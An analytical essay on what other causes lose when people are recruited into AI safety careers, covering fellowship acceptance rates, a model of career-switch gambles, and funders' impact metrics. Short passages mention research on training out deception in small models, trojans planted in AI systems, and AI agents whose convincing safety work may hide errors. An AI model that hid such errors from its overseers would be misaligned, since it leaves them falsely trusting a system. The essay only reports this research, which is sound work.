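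On 18 May 2026 Hazem added a warning to the post. A member of the forecasting group Samotsvety had pointed out that the group's estimate of the risk was 25 percent, not the 0.75 percent Hazem had attributed to it. The error had made AI safety look less valuable, since using 25 percent would multiply the result by about 33. A forecast Hazem had cited for the arrival of human-level AI didn't exist. Hazem thought other numbers were probably wrong too, and now endorsed the post only as an illustration of what sceptical assumptions imply. The Samotsvety member thought most of the other inputs looked reasonable.

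Hazem had found only one earlier attempt, a 2022 post called *Expected impact of a career in AI safety under different opinions*. Taylor, a doctoral student in quantum physics, wrote it and worked through several sets of beliefs about AI and the future. Taylor concluded that a person would need an unusual combination of confident beliefs to think a safety career had little expected value. The first version divided the whole field's effect by the number of people in it. Taylor added a correction after a commenter objected that the thousandth researcher adds less than the average one. Hazem also adopted an idea from the comments, a fixed reduction in risk per doubling.

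Taylor's estimate compared AI safety with a regular career in academia or something similar. Taylor said they had "no idea" whether other careers aimed at the long-term future were worth more or less than AI safety, so the estimate can't be used to work out how much to deduct for someone who leaves biosecurity.

*How much does work in AI safety help the world* introduced an interactive tool for estimating the probability that one more researcher would avert an existential catastrophe. *Estimates of the expected utility gain of AI safety research* (2026), which took its author a couple of hours, gives a best guess that a year of safety research is worth £62.5 million in donations and a cautious estimate that it saves about one life. A nurse or vaccine researcher who saves two lives a year would do harm by moving to AI safety if the cautious estimate is right, but the loss would be negligible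 next to the gain if the best guess is. The paper also divides the field's effect equally among its members, which probably makes both figures too high for a newcomer.

### A judgement between causes

Todd's fraction is easy to use when both jobs serve the same cause. If a malaria researcher moves to a laboratory where the work will prevent ten times as many deaths, the deduction is 10 percent, whatever one thinks about AI. If the researcher moves to AI safety instead, the deduction depends on how one compares reducing the risk from AI with preventing malaria. A supporter who thinks the new job does ten times as much good will deduct 10 percent. A sceptic may agree about everything else, including how good the researcher is, but will deduct 100 percent if they think AI safety work achieves a tenth of what the supporter believes.

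A funder has to act on its own judgement about causes, and one that has judged carefully is justified in deducting only a little for the work its recruits would otherwise have done. But the small deduction follows from that judgement, so it can't be used to defend it. Someone who doubts that AI safety is so much more important than malaria has no reason to accept the 10 percent figure.

The very large ratios that supporters cite often include such judgements. *Effectiveness is a conjunction of multipliers* shows how an imaginary donor could do about 20 million times as much good by making a series of better choices. One of those choices, helping farmed animals instead of people, accounts for a factor of ten. According to the publisher's description of Todd's 2026 career guide, *80,000 Hours*, some careers have hundreds of times more impact than others. That would imply a deduction below 1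 percent for someone who moved from the bottom of that range to the top. But a person who has already chosen malaria control because it does a lot of good starts well above the bottom.

Hazem's estimate also depends on a judgement of this kind, because most of the 90 billion people at stake are future generations. Counting only the 8 billion alive today would reduce the $5.1 million to roughly $450,000 a year. A health worker's old job would then need to save only about 57 lives a year for the deduction to reach 50 percent, and someone who runs a vaccination programme could plausibly save that many.

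Counting future generations favors AI safety less strongly when the recruit comes from biosecurity, since preventing an extinction-level pandemic would protect them too. The comparison then depends on how large each risk is and how much one more person can reduce it. *Longtermists should work on AI* argues that people who care most about the distant future should strongly consider working on AI, but its author identifies the comparison with biological risks as the main place the argument could fail.

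Hazem's post cites domain experts who put the risk of extinction from causes other than AI at roughly 3 percent a century, four times the 0.75 percent that the calculation uses for AI. If pandemics make up much of that 3 percent and are as easy to reduce as the risk from AI, moving people from biosecurity to AI safety might achieve nothing or do harm. If the calculation used Samotsvety's 25 percent for AI instead, the risk from AI would be about eight times the risk from other causes. Michael Dickens suggested in a comment that comparing AI safety with other work on the long-term future would be more useful than comparing it with GiveWell, and Hazem agreed.

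### Able recruits and hidden losses

The group calculation above assumed that every recruit had done the same amount of good before moving. That is unlikely if ability carries over between fields. 80,000 Hours notes that the most capable people often have good alternatives.

Suppose a programme recruits ten people. Nine of them do 10 units of good each in AI safety and the tenth does 110, for a total of 200. The funder learns from a survey that a typical recruit did 2 units in their old field, so it assumes a loss of 20 and deducts 10 percent. But if the tenth recruit was also eleven times as productive as the others in their old field, that person did 22 units there. The total loss is then 40, and the deduction should be 20 percent.

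Exceptional recruits reduce the deduction only if they would have been less exceptional elsewhere. That may be true of someone with a rare gift for machine learning who would have been an ordinary doctor. It seems less likely for a founder or a manager, whose skills are useful almost anywhere, and Bergal says that field-building suits people who are entrepreneurial, socially skilled or good at operations. Todd's argument is stronger where the jobs themselves differ in value, since a better job can raise anyone's impact, whatever their ability.

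A favourable average can also include many people who should have stayed where they were. In the earlier group, half the recruits did ten times as much good as before and half did the same amount, so the deduction was 18 percent. If the second half instead did only half as much good as before, a pair with one recruit from each half would produce 10.5 units of good, up from 2. The deduction would rise only to 19 percent, even though half the moves would be mistakes. The programme would do better to turn the second half away, because the net gain per pair would rise from 8.5 units to 9 and it would save the cost of training them.

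Some recruits may do harm in the new job. Dickens argued in a comment on Hazem's post that much past safety research had sped up AI development by making the technology easier to sell. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, thought that the hard part of a safety career was making sure its effect was positive at all. If a recruit's new work is harmful, losing the old work adds to the damage, and there is no benefit from which to deduct a percentage.

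Some recruits also go to work on making AI more capable. A commenter speaking for MATS under Bergal's post said that MATS alumni hold about eight safety jobs for every capabilities job. They guessed that one typical new safety researcher makes up for about 100 new capabilities researchers. If so, the programme as a whole does far more good than harm, but that gives no reason to recruit the people who go into capabilities.

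Programmes can try to spot these people before they move. According to one reply to the public-health question, Kairos has worded its decision emails to nudge applicants whose strengths may lie elsewhere towards other options, and to encourage those who might read too much into a rejection.

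## The view that the cost is large enough to change who is recruited

Most critics of AI safety recruitment accept that the field needs people, but think recruitment attracts some who would do more good where they are and encourages many others who try and never get in. Their evidence includes fellowships' published acceptance rates and Anthropic's comparison of AI agents with human safety researchers, but the rest of their case is argument and anecdote. Nobody has measured how much useful work people abandon for a move that fails, or how many people other causes lose when student groups turn to AI.

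### A decade of experience

The reader who raised opportunity cost in a comment on Bergal's post, *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, couldn't see why someone who had spent ten years feeding homeless people, or who had a background in public health, should work on AI safety. The reader argued that such people are already good at something that helps society, and that it is strange to ignore that. The reader had met dozens of them who seemed to be under pressure to work on AI whatever their skills or interests.

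The economic principle behind this is comparative advantage: people should do the work in which their lead over others is greatest, even if they are better at everything. Suppose an AI safety organisation and a health charity each have one post to fill. An experienced public-health manager would do 12 units of good a year in the AI safety post and 10 in the health post. A recent graduate would do 9 and 2. The manager is the better candidate for both posts, but the total is 14 with the manager in AI safety and the graduate in health, and 19 the other way round.

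This result depends on there being only one AI safety post. If the organisation could hire both, both should go, because each would do more good there than at the charity. The result also depends on how much AI safety matters. Someone who values AI safety work at three times the figures above would send the manager even with only one post, since 36 + 2 is slightly more than 27 + 10. So the argument from experience works best where good AI safety posts are scarce and the two causes are not too far apart in importance.

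Experience can also go to waste after a move. One person interviewed for *New talent is coming to AI safety* had about fifteen years of senior experience in digital products, but found that AI safety organisations couldn't identify a way to use it. The public-health worker who had heard that former officials are too rigid objected that people in public health constantly have to decide how to handle new problems with too little information. If that is right, some employers are turning down people whose experience would have been useful and who may already have left their old field.

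All of this evidence is anecdotal, including another commenter's reply about two successful doctors. The published fellowship classes contain few people from health or aid, which suggests that the dozens of people the reader mentioned are not typical of those who get in. They could still be typical of people who try and fail, but that is hard to check because nobody publishes biographies of rejected applicants.

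### Moves that fail

AI safety fellowships reject most applications. MATS made offers to about 5 percent of its 2,200 applicants for summer 2026 and put another 63 on a waiting list. About 600 reached the final stage, and roughly one in five of those received an offer. *Pivotal Research Fellowship applications are open* gives a typical acceptance rate of around 3 percent for Pivotal, another research fellowship, and 1 to 5 percent for similar programmes. In *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results* (2025), an applicant reports that SPAR, a remote mentoring programme run by Kairos, accepted about 18 percent in that round.

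These rates exaggerate how many people fail in the end, because many apply to several programmes or try again later. Those who get in have much better prospects. According to MATS, 75 percent of its alumni from before 2026 now work in AI alignment, transparency and security.

The applications themselves take fairly little time. The SPAR applicant also spent 22 hours on MATS: four on the general form, 13 on applications to particular research groups, and five on a coding test and a work test. If all 2,200 applicants for summer 2026 had spent four hours and the 600 finalists another 18, the total would have been about 19,600 hours, or 163 for each offer. That is around a month of full-time work, which is not much if the process finds good researchers.

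People who leave a job to try to enter AI safety give up far more. Most of the people interviewed for *New talent is coming to AI safety* had put hundreds of hours into applications, courses and similar efforts. One went through eight stages over eight months for a post managing a small team. In 2017, one person quit their job to study machine learning, after discussing the plan with several people and in a career-advice session at 80,000 Hours. A year later they had no offer from any of the AI safety organisations they had applied to, and felt burned out.

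*How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* draws on rejection letters from more than 20 organisations, collected by a writer who has received a number of rejections. Almost all of them encouraged people to reapply. Nearly half recommended BlueDot, which is frustrating advice for anyone who has already taken its courses. The post proposes separate letters for people who narrowly missed out, people who need more training, people who chose the wrong track and people who are unlikely to succeed at all. The writer worries that rejected applicants will give up on AI safety. That would be a loss if they had nothing better to do, but a good nurse or civil servant who returns to their old work may have made the right decision.

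### A model of the gamble

*Advice to pivot into AI safety is likely miscalibrated* discusses when it makes sense to take this risk. Its example is Alice, a software engineer in her mid-thirties who gives about a tenth of her income to effective charities. She has saved enough to spend six months looking for a job in AI safety. Her current job does no good or harm in itself, so the public loses only her donations while she searches.

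The model starts with Alice's own decision. Searching costs her c dollars a year in lost pay and savings. She can apply for r jobs a year, and each application succeeds with the same probability. A new job would make her better off by S dollars a year, counting both her pay and the good she thinks she would do. She discounts future benefits at a rate d. The gamble breaks even when each application has this chance of success:

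break-even chance = (c × d) / (r × S)

Suppose searching costs Alice $50,000 a year and she can apply for 24 jobs a year, so each application costs $2,083. The new job would leave her $60,000 a year less to spend. She values the work at $100,000 a year but would stop giving away $18,000, so her net annual gain, S, is 100,000 − 60,000 − 18,000 = $22,000. If she discounts the future by a third each year, a lasting gain is worth three times its annual value, or $66,000. She therefore breaks even if each application has about a 3.2 percent chance of success ($2,083 / $66,000).

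In six months Alice can make 12 applications. If each has a 3.2 percent chance of success, she has a 32 percent chance of at least one offer, so it can be reasonable for her to try even though she will probably fail. Advice to people like Alice can therefore be sound for each of them and still lead to many failures. Her true odds are likely to be worse than 32 percent, because an applicant who is wrong for one job is often wrong for similar ones.

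For the field as a whole, Alice's pay doesn't matter, because money she loses goes to somebody else. What matters is how much the field gains from having one more applicant to choose from, and how much good that applicant stops doing in order to search. If ability varies moderately, the gain is roughly

yearly gain from one more applicant = jobs × average value / applicants

The average value is what a typical applicant would achieve in the job each year. If this is $100,000 and there are 24 jobs, one more applicant adds $10,000 a year when there are 240 applicants, but only $1,000 when there are 2,400. These gains are again worth three times their annual value. A six-month search by someone like Alice costs the public $9,000 in donations, so extra applicants are worthwhile until there are about 800 in total, at which point 3 percent get a job.

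If the applicants have useful jobs, the best number of applicants is much smaller. Suppose each of them stops doing health work worth $100,000 a year for six months. Each search then costs the public $50,000, and the field should stop encouraging people to apply at about 144 applicants, when 17 percent succeed. An acceptance rate of 3 percent may be fine for software engineers who donate a little, but far too low for health workers who have to stop work to apply. Students and people who apply in the evenings give up much less.

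With 800 applicants, the average person hired would do about $450,000 of good a year. But each successful applicant adds only $100,000 on average, because the person who would otherwise have been hired is usually almost as good.

If ability is fat-tailed, the model supports a very wide search, because one more applicant might be exceptional. In one of the post's examples of this case, the best number of applicants is around 11,600. The author doesn't know which version is closer to the truth.

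Mentors' average ratings of MATS fellows stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 over four cohorts, which is weak evidence that a growing pool of applicants did not keep producing much better fellows. But mentors may have raised their standards, and MATS may have used the larger pool to fill more places. The model also assumes that employers always hire the best candidates. At MATS, information from the applications explained between 8 and 34 percent of the variation in mentors' later ratings, depending on the cohort. Scores on a coding test helped to predict who got in, but not how well they did. Because selection is this unreliable, a larger pool is worth less than the model implies.

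The post also argues that too many people will apply even if each allows for the person they would displace, but it relies on a misleading comparison. By its estimate, the public would want people to stop applying once one more applicant adds less than $18,000 a year, while Alice would continue until that figure fell to about $690. The $18,000 is the public's loss from a full year of searching, but the $690 is based on Alice's cost for a single application. On the figures above, a year of searching costs Alice $50,000 and the public $18,000, so she has more reason to stop than the public does. Too many people may still apply if they count everything they would do in the new job as their own contribution, or overlook how useful their old work was.

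The model also counts the public's losses only while people are searching, as if everyone who failed then returned to their old work. In the earlier example, health work lost 5 units a year when Anna left, and her move was worth 8 a year after subtracting that loss. If those who fail can't get their old jobs back and end up in work of no particular value, more than 5 in 13 people like Anna, or about 38 percent, have to succeed for the moves to do more good than harm.

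*Advice to pivot into AI safety is reasonably failure prone*, an earlier version of the post, suggests that the same reasoning applies to biosecurity, global health and other fields with few openings. Someone who leaves AI safety to look for work in global health could also end up working in neither field.

A commenter on the later version donated only to animal welfare and was thinking of moving to AI safety. Alice could count her lost donations against her own future work for the same cause, but this donor would be taking money from one cause to give labour to another. The author agreed that the model avoids this difficulty by expressing everything in donation-equivalent dollars.

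The post's practical advice is fairly modest. It recommends that people apply for a few jobs before they resign, and that those who need a career-transition grant stay in their jobs if a major funder turns them down. It asks employers to publish how many applicants pass each stage of hiring, and advisers to check their predictions about who will succeed. These steps would mainly discourage experienced people with a lot to lose, and the post accepts that the gamble is better for people early in their careers.

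A commenter under Bergal's post proposed insurance instead. A funder would promise selected people who try field-building $2,000 to $5,000 a month for up to five years if they fail and can't find another decent job. This could cost as much as $300,000 a person, though the commenter expected most to find work soon. The insurance would not help the clients or patients these people left.

### New researchers and AI agents

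AI systems can now do some of the work that fellowships train people to do. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked AI agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour in small language models, including deception and telling users what they want to hear. The agents read earlier research, proposed a way to train the model, tried it for about half an hour and used the score to decide what to do next.

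For comparison, the study collected 30 ideas from 28 human researchers, who had worked on AI safety for 2.5 years on average and had each published on at least one of the problems. They had up to eight hours to develop an idea. Their ideas covered seven of the ten problems. On all seven, the agents found a better method than the best human one, after 6.4 hours on average. Running an agent cost about $4 an hour, while the researchers received $150 an hour. Five agents worked on each problem, so 6.4 hours of their work cost about $130, plus computing time for the training, compared with up to $1,200 for a human idea.

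The contest favoured the agents because they could learn from their results, while the researchers had to submit an idea without seeing how it performed. The agents' best method was also the highest scorer of roughly 150, so luck probably helped. For these reasons, Chen and colleagues do not treat the result as a direct comparison.

A second experiment bears more directly on what a new researcher would add. In 30 runs the agents started from a human idea, and in another 30 they chose their own direction. The two groups did about equally well, so a suggestion from someone with a couple of years' experience made no clear difference, at least on problems where a benchmark can score the answer. The agents still relied on benchmarks that people had chosen and literature that people had written.

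A commenter under Bergal's post had already guessed that perhaps half of the people who start serious work on AI safety in the next year will never become as good at research as the best AI systems. The commenter expected AI to reach the level of top human experts around 2028, and would already give less priority to programmes for beginners. The Anthropic study doesn't test this guess, but if it is right, it matters a lot for someone like Anna. If there is an even chance that hiring her will soon add nothing, the expected gain falls from 13 units a year to 6.5. The health charity and Omar's old employer still lose 5 between them, so the net value of her move falls from 8 to 1.5. AI may eventually reduce the value of her health work too, though much of that work involves dealing with patients and local officials in person.

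*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that safety research includes important "fuzzy" tasks whose results people can't easily check. AI agents could make serious mistakes in convincing work on these tasks, and researchers would then wrongly believe that a system was safe. If this is right, people who can find such mistakes will become more valuable as AI does more of the research. That is a reason to recruit unusually good judges of research, and perhaps a weaker reason to recruit large numbers of beginners.

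One reader disagreed with the commenter's guess. The reader argued that very little of the good done by people in AI safety comes from their research, and that much more comes from helping others understand the risks. The reader added that new recruits already use AI to improve their work. The commenter accepted that the argument applies much less to policy and communications, but replied that people who can't contribute to research will struggle to find mentors and collaborators.

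Field-builders are also putting more effort into finding people for policy, operations and communications, as a commenter told the reader who had asked about opportunity cost. For example, *MATS Autumn 2026 Fellowship* announces a track for people who want to found organisations or do field-building. But Kairos and Constellation expected far more research fellows than other fellows in 2026, so most recruits will still be training for the kind of work that AI is becoming able to do.

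The demand for other skills also makes a loss to other fields more likely, since a health charity needs good operations managers too. And a shortage in AI safety doesn't mean every candidate is badly needed. The post that drew 670 applications was for someone to run special projects, not a researcher.

### Student groups and other causes

Other causes can also lose potential recruits to AI safety. MacAskill (2025), in *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, observes that AI safety groups are often displacing effective altruism groups on university campuses. Effective altruism groups usually introduce students to several causes, such as global health, farmed animals and AI, and some members go into each, whereas AI safety groups introduce them only to AI. A student who might have become a malaria researcher may therefore never consider that career, and no employer will notice the loss.

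MacAskill gives no figures for how often this happens. Another member of the movement, in an openly fictionalised account, describes a retreat held by a former effective altruism group that had adopted a neutral name. Almost all of the programme was about AI. When a speaker talked about earning money in order to donate it, the audience reacted much like people who had never heard the idea. The author is troubled by 80,000 Hours' decision to concentrate on AI, because comparing causes was once central to its work. If fewer people compare causes, fewer will notice when the next recruit would do more good outside AI safety.

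People can share that concern without thinking that AI matters less than other problems. MacAskill expects AI to transform society, yet thinks people would generally do more good in neglected areas than as additional technical safety researchers. These areas include the moral status of AI systems and the danger that a small group could use AI to seize power. AI safety has MATS and many other fellowships to train newcomers, while most of these areas have almost nothing. On this view, a student who joins a technical fellowship may be giving up more valuable work that also concerns AI. MacAskill concedes that these areas still have few organisations to join, so many people would have to do something else first.

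AI safety could also suffer from the decline of effective altruism groups. MacAskill reports the view that people from the movement tend to be far more effective in AI safety than others, because they look for important work that nobody else is doing. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* describes a 2023 survey in which a quarter of 329 respondents named a university group among the four biggest influences on their careers. But most of those influences date from 2020 to 2022, and Bergal says newcomers now more often encounter AI safety directly. The field may need these groups less than it did.

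MacAskill doesn't want the movement to fade away or return to its original causes. He proposes a "third way", in which it would help society through the arrival of very advanced AI while continuing its work on global health and animal welfare. Perhaps 15 percent of its people would work outside the traditional causes at first, and later 30 percent or more. The retreat story also says that there is no crisis yet, and that many of the people who now identify only with AI safety have good reasons to do so.

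The movement also appears to be growing. Introducing an interview with MacAskill, the podcast host Robert Wiblin reports that the community is expanding by about 20 percent a year. Donations through effective giving rose by 40 to 50 percent in a year, to about $1.8 billion. More than 10,000 people have pledged to give away a tenth of their income.

These figures count against the idea that AI safety is shrinking the effective altruism movement as a whole. But they don't separate people by cause, so a community that grows by 20 percent could still be sending fewer graduates into global health. Donations don't answer the question either, because a charity may receive more money while finding it harder to hire. A better test would compare where members of AI safety groups and effective altruism groups work a few years after they graduate. It would also have to allow for students who join an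 AI safety group but would never have joined an effective altruism group, since recruiting them takes nobody away from effective altruism's other causes.

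## What funders and career organisations record

Funders and career organisations have measured the results of recruitment in several ways. Most of these measures account for people who would have entered AI safety anyway, but hardly any include a value for the work that the other recruits gave up. Those that do tend to set it near zero or leave the comparison to the recruit.

### Research years

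The Center for AI Safety's *Cost-effectiveness of professional field-building programs for AI safety research* (2023) is one of the most explicit attempts to model the benefits of recruitment. The Center, an American non-profit, commissioned models that use quality-adjusted research years (QARYs) to compare prizes, conference events and student courses on a single scale.

One QARY is a year of full-time work, done now, by a research scientist of average ability in machine learning who is at the peak of their productivity. The topic has to be as relevant to AI safety as adversarial robustness, the study of how to stop people fooling AI systems with specially designed inputs. The Center scales the year up or down for anyone who differs from this standard. A professor counts as ten scientists, for example, and an engineer or doctoral student as a tenth of one. For each participant,

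QARYs = scientist-equivalence × ability × the sum over 60 years of (research time × relevance × productivity × time discount × chance of still working in AI)

A programme's benefit is the expected number of QARYs with it minus the expected number without it. Accounting for displaced careers requires this subtraction, so the result depends on how many QARYs people's previous work is worth.

In the Center's simplest example, a programme costs $100,000 and reaches 100 researchers, who all carry on working for 60 years at full productivity. Without the programme they would all study topics of limited relevance to AI safety, which the Center values at zero. With it, each has a 1 percent chance of working on adversarial robustness instead. That is worth 60 × 0.01 = 0.6 QARYs per person, so the programme produces

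100 × (0.6 − 0) = 60 QARYs

or 600 per million dollars.

Suppose instead that a year of the old research was worth v QARYs. Each participant would then add 0.6 × (1 − v). The programme would produce 54 QARYs if v were 0.1 and 30 if v were 0.5, and it would do harm if v were above 1. The formula works with any of these values, so setting v to zero is a choice. A participant who would otherwise have used machine learning to find tumours in medical scans might well have done as much good there as in adversarial robustness.

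The Center's estimates for real programmes sometimes use a figure slightly above zero. One of them was the Trojan Detection Challenge, a competition to find trojans, which are hidden behaviours that somebody has planted in an AI system. The Center rated this research as ten times as relevant as adversarial robustness. It assumed that the scientists, professors and doctoral students who entered were already 50 percent likely to be doing such work, and otherwise worked on topics with a relevance of 0.1. Their average relevance was therefore (10 + 0.1) / 2 = 5.05. The Center then assumed that the competition would shift 2 percent of their research towards trojans and raise the average to 5.15. (Shifting 2 percent of all their research would give about 5.25, so the 2 percent seems to apply only to the less relevant half.)

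Each year of research that moves to trojans gains 10 and loses 0.1, so the displaced work reduces the gain by 1 percent. Todd's range for career changes was 10 to 50 percent. The Center's figure is so low because it counts only the old topic's value to AI safety. A topic that is useless for AI safety but valuable to hospitals gets the same 0.1 as one that is useless for both.

This may not matter much for a contest or an evening event, since most participants keep their jobs and change their research only slightly. It matters more for the Center's models of student programmes, which use the same unit. The models count both a student who would have become a doctor and one who would have done nothing useful as producing zero QARYs without the programme.

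The Center for AI Safety acknowledges that its unit, the QARY, implicitly gives no value to the labour of politicians, lobbyists or military leaders. If a government official retrains as a safety researcher, the model also records a gain and no loss. The Center suggests that users could set a fixed exchange rate between QARYs and other goods. A funder could then subtract the value of the official's old job from the gain.

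The time discount can make the deduction much larger. The Center treats research done a year from now as 20 percent less valuable than research done today, mainly because new research topics grow quickly and the first people to work on them have more influence. At that rate, a 40-year career in AI safety research is worth about five years of research done now. This reasoning hardly applies to an established field like malaria control. If health work keeps its value, a recruit who leaves it for 40 years gives up 40 years' worth of present health work. An AI safety job that does ten times as much good each year would be worth 50 years of that work over the same career, so the deduction would be 80 percent instead of 10. If health work loses 3 percent of its value a year, the deduction is 47 percent. A recruit who returns to health work after a few years gives up much less, so the deduction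 also depends on how long the recruit stays in AI safety.

All of these results depend on guesses about relevance. The Center asked practitioners what participants were working on and how a programme might have changed it, and called this "not a robust method". Switching from one plausible view of relevance to another could change the final estimate more than a thousandfold. The Center recommended comparing participants' research records before and after a programme with those of a control group. This comparison would also show what participants had stopped working on.

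### Plan changes

80,000 Hours has been measuring career changes for much longer, and in its early years it came closer to valuing the careers people left. Its *Plan change analysis and cost effectiveness* counts 107 significant plan changes up to December 2013. A change was significant if someone's confidence in a mission, cause or next step had moved by at least 20 percentage points, they credited 80,000 Hours, and there was a plausible explanation of how it happened. A person whose chance of going to medical school rose from 55 to 75 percent would just meet the first condition.

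Many of the 107 had decided to take well-paid jobs and donate part of their salaries. 80,000 Hours looked at what seven of the largest donors would have done otherwise. Four would have had corporate careers and given less, so it saw little loss in their cases. The other three would probably have become academics, and it counted their forgone academic work as a likely loss. The size of that loss depended on how much good academic work does, and 80,000 Hours did not estimate it.

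A second calculation used years of work. People change jobs about every four years, so a 20 percent shift in plans redirects 0.8 years of work. The 107 such shifts therefore redirect about 86 years. By then 80,000 Hours had used 13 years of its team's time and £147,000, which it counted as another five years, for a total of 18. To make up for those 18 years, the new work had to be about 20 percent more valuable than the work people would otherwise have done.

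This approach is sensible because the new career has to do more good than the old one would have. 80,000 Hours believed its recommended careers did several times as much good as "conventional careers", but it listed the value of conventional careers among its main uncertainties. Before they changed their plans, most of the 107 had been heading for corporate jobs, academia, or social careers such as teaching and non-profit work. An average across that group is weak evidence of what a good teacher or medical researcher would have achieved.

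80,000 Hours spent £250,000 in 2016 but estimated its full opportunity cost at perhaps £350,000 to £500,000, because its staff could have taken well-paid jobs and donated the money (80,000 Hours, 2016). The opportunity cost of its users' careers is harder to estimate this way, because users came from many kinds of work and often would not have donated much.

By 2017, the careers organisation 80,000 Hours counted a plan change when someone said its advice had led them to switch from path A to path B and they expected to do more good as a result. It then added up the ratings of all the changes. The total accounts for the old career through the person's own comparison of the two paths. Someone who leaves a vaccine laboratory can probably judge their own work there well, but they may know much less about how the laboratory will manage without them, and they have just been talking to people who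 recommend path B.

The organisation later concentrated on changes rated 100, which usually involved more senior jobs. The *80,000 Hours 2018 annual review* reports that the value of more than $1 million came from asking donors and researchers what it was worth to get someone into such a job one to three years sooner. If the person would have made the same move two years later, only two years of work in their old field should be subtracted, rather than the whole of their old career. Two years of a senior official's work can still be a large loss.

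80,000 Hours moved to two new measures in 2019. One was the discounted, impact-adjusted peak year (DIPY). It counts a career change in years of work at the height of a career, adjusted for how much good the work does and discounted for time.

Brenton Mayer, who had run impact evaluation at 80,000 Hours, later listed the measure's faults in a discussion of the organisation's review of 2021 and 2022. Results arrive years late and take hundreds of hours to produce. They depend on judgement calls, and assessors often disagree with each other and with their own earlier judgements. Most of the evidence comes from interviews by the organisation's own staff, and interviewees may say what they think the staff want to hear. The case studies are confidential. The measure captures only a small part of the organisation's impact, and it leaves out externalities, which are effects on third parties. Mayer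 gave no examples, but a former employer's loss when a recruit leaves would be one.

A researcher who had assessed 80,000 Hours for potential donors objected instead that the impact adjustment depends on how much weight the assessor gives each cause, and that those weights can differ by several orders of magnitude. Suppose a move from health to AI safety redirects five peak years. If a year of AI safety work is worth ten years of health work, the net gain is 50 health years minus the five lost, or 45. If the two are equally valuable, the net gain is zero. The researcher thought that a sceptic about AI risk could reasonably reach zero or a negative number, and that outside funders would find the estimate hard to check. Someone who ran a similar service for animal charities replied that the method had the same problem there but was still useful for internal decisions. That seems right, because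 a team can use its own weights to choose between two programmes, though it can't expect a health charity to accept the total.

The other new measure, the criteria-based plan change, avoids these weights. It counts a new job or graduate course only if there is at least a 30 percent chance that the person would not have taken it without 80,000 Hours. 80,000 Hours (2020) recorded 188 such changes that year. In the 2022 user survey, 1,021 people said 80,000 Hours had increased their impact, and 266 of them met the criteria. If the chance was exactly 30 percent in every case, the advice caused about 80 moves, and a funder should count the losses from 80 old jobs instead of 266.

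Staff rated 19 of the 266 as the most impressive and another 69 as moderately impressive, based on how much 80,000 Hours had influenced the change and how promising the new career looked. Neither the test nor the ratings took into account the value of the old jobs, so someone who left a dull job in advertising could get the same rating as someone who left a tuberculosis programme.

In 2020, 80,000 Hours said it had improved its evaluation methods after criticism two years earlier and had taken steps to limit the negative side effects of its work. It also removed one of its top plan changes after re-examining the case. It could use the same interviews to ask about the job each person left. That question matters more now because 80,000 Hours decided in 2025 to concentrate on AI.

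### Surveys of people in the field

Coefficient Giving has twice surveyed people who work on large-scale risks, or might do so, about what influenced their careers. Rose's *Introduction & Takeaways* describes the first survey, which Coefficient Giving ran in 2020 under its old name, Open Philanthropy. The funder wanted to know which organisations, books and groups had helped people into this work, so that it could make better grants.

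For its invitation-only survey, Open Philanthropy asked advisers in AI safety, biosecurity and related fields to nominate people whose careers they expected to do a great deal of good. It invited 242 people and received 217 replies. It paid respondents $200 each to answer questions about their lives and influences, which probably took them about three hours.

Under one of the nomination guidelines, advisers were to imagine that something would permanently block a person from working in the field, and to nominate that person only if they would give up a $150,000 donation to their second-favourite organisation to prevent it. Advisers interpreted this loosely, but a health funder could ask its own experts the same question to estimate the cost of losing a programme manager who is about to join an AI fellowship. If the health experts would give up $300,000 in donations to keep the manager and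 the AI experts would give up $150,000 to get them, the move looks doubtful. The two sums are comparable only if both groups would otherwise give the money to equally good organisations, and judging that requires another comparison between causes.

Open Philanthropy asked survey respondents what had most increased their expected positive impact, so some may have allowed for what they would otherwise have done. It then gave each respondent a weight, its best guess at the good their whole career would do "from a longtermist perspective", which puts great importance on the distant future. Two AI researchers might each have a weight of 100 and give all the credit to the same fellowship. Without it, the first would have worked in biosecurity with a weight of 80, and the second in a bank with a weight of zero. Their answers would count equally in the weighted results, though the fellowship added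 five times as much in the second case.

Rose cautions that the survey is "primarily data about success stories". It includes very few people who set out towards this work and then turned away, and it excludes the colleagues respondents left behind. Respondents first heard of effective altruism or similar ideas at age 20 on average, so many of them had no established career to give up. They thought 16 would have been the best age to hear of these ideas. If recruiters reach people at that age, it will be even harder to say what they would have done instead.

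Bergal reports that respondents to the second survey, in 2023, named their four biggest influences without being shown a list of options. Sixty percent named at least one programme or organisation that the capacity-building team was funding, and 20 percent named 80,000 Hours. This is fairly good evidence that the programmes affect what people do, although respondents were chosen partly because they were already doing promising work.

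Survey data on how strongly a programme influenced people is not evidence about the value of the careers they gave up. A programme can influence someone who would have run a vaccination campaign as strongly as someone who would otherwise have done nothing useful. To tell these cases apart, those running the survey would have to ask what each person would probably be doing now, and then ask people in that field how much that person's absence matters.

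Bergal's appendix on the possible harms of capacity-building includes misrepresenting important ideas to a wide audience, putting off people who might have been sympathetic, and giving influence to people who go on to damage the field. It doesn't mention the work people would otherwise have done elsewhere. The list gives only examples, but the omission suggests that the loss to other causes is not among the first harms a funder of this work thinks of.

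### Donations and careers

Coefficient Giving already makes a comparable subtraction when it evaluates charities that raise money for other charities. According to *Request for Proposals*, its call for such projects, Coefficient Giving adjusts the money raised for how effective the receiving charities are and how likely the donors were to give to high-impact charities anyway, then divides the result by what the fundraiser spent.

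Coefficient Giving reports that its grantees raised about $180 million in 2023 and $250 million in 2024. After these two adjustments, it counted about $160 million, or 37 percent of the total. A fundraiser that persuades someone to move a gift from one excellent charity to another gets little credit under this method.

A recruiter could receive credit in the same way. Suppose a fellowship places ten people in AI safety, where each does 10 units of good. Two of them leave health jobs where they each did 8 units, and the other eight leave work of no particular social value. The fellowship gets credit for 100 − 16 = 84 units. The arithmetic is no harder than it is for donations, but the figures are harder to get, because the amount of a gift to a malaria charity is known, while the value of a year of someone's work on malaria has to be estimated.

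Open Philanthropy is also unusually well placed to make the comparison. Its *Effective Giving and Careers* explains that the careers programme works from the perspective of the global health and wellbeing portfolio, while capacity-building works from that of the catastrophic risks portfolio. When a health worker moves to AI safety, one portfolio may lose what the other gains. Open Philanthropy already has to decide how to divide money between the two, and it could weigh people's work in a similar way.

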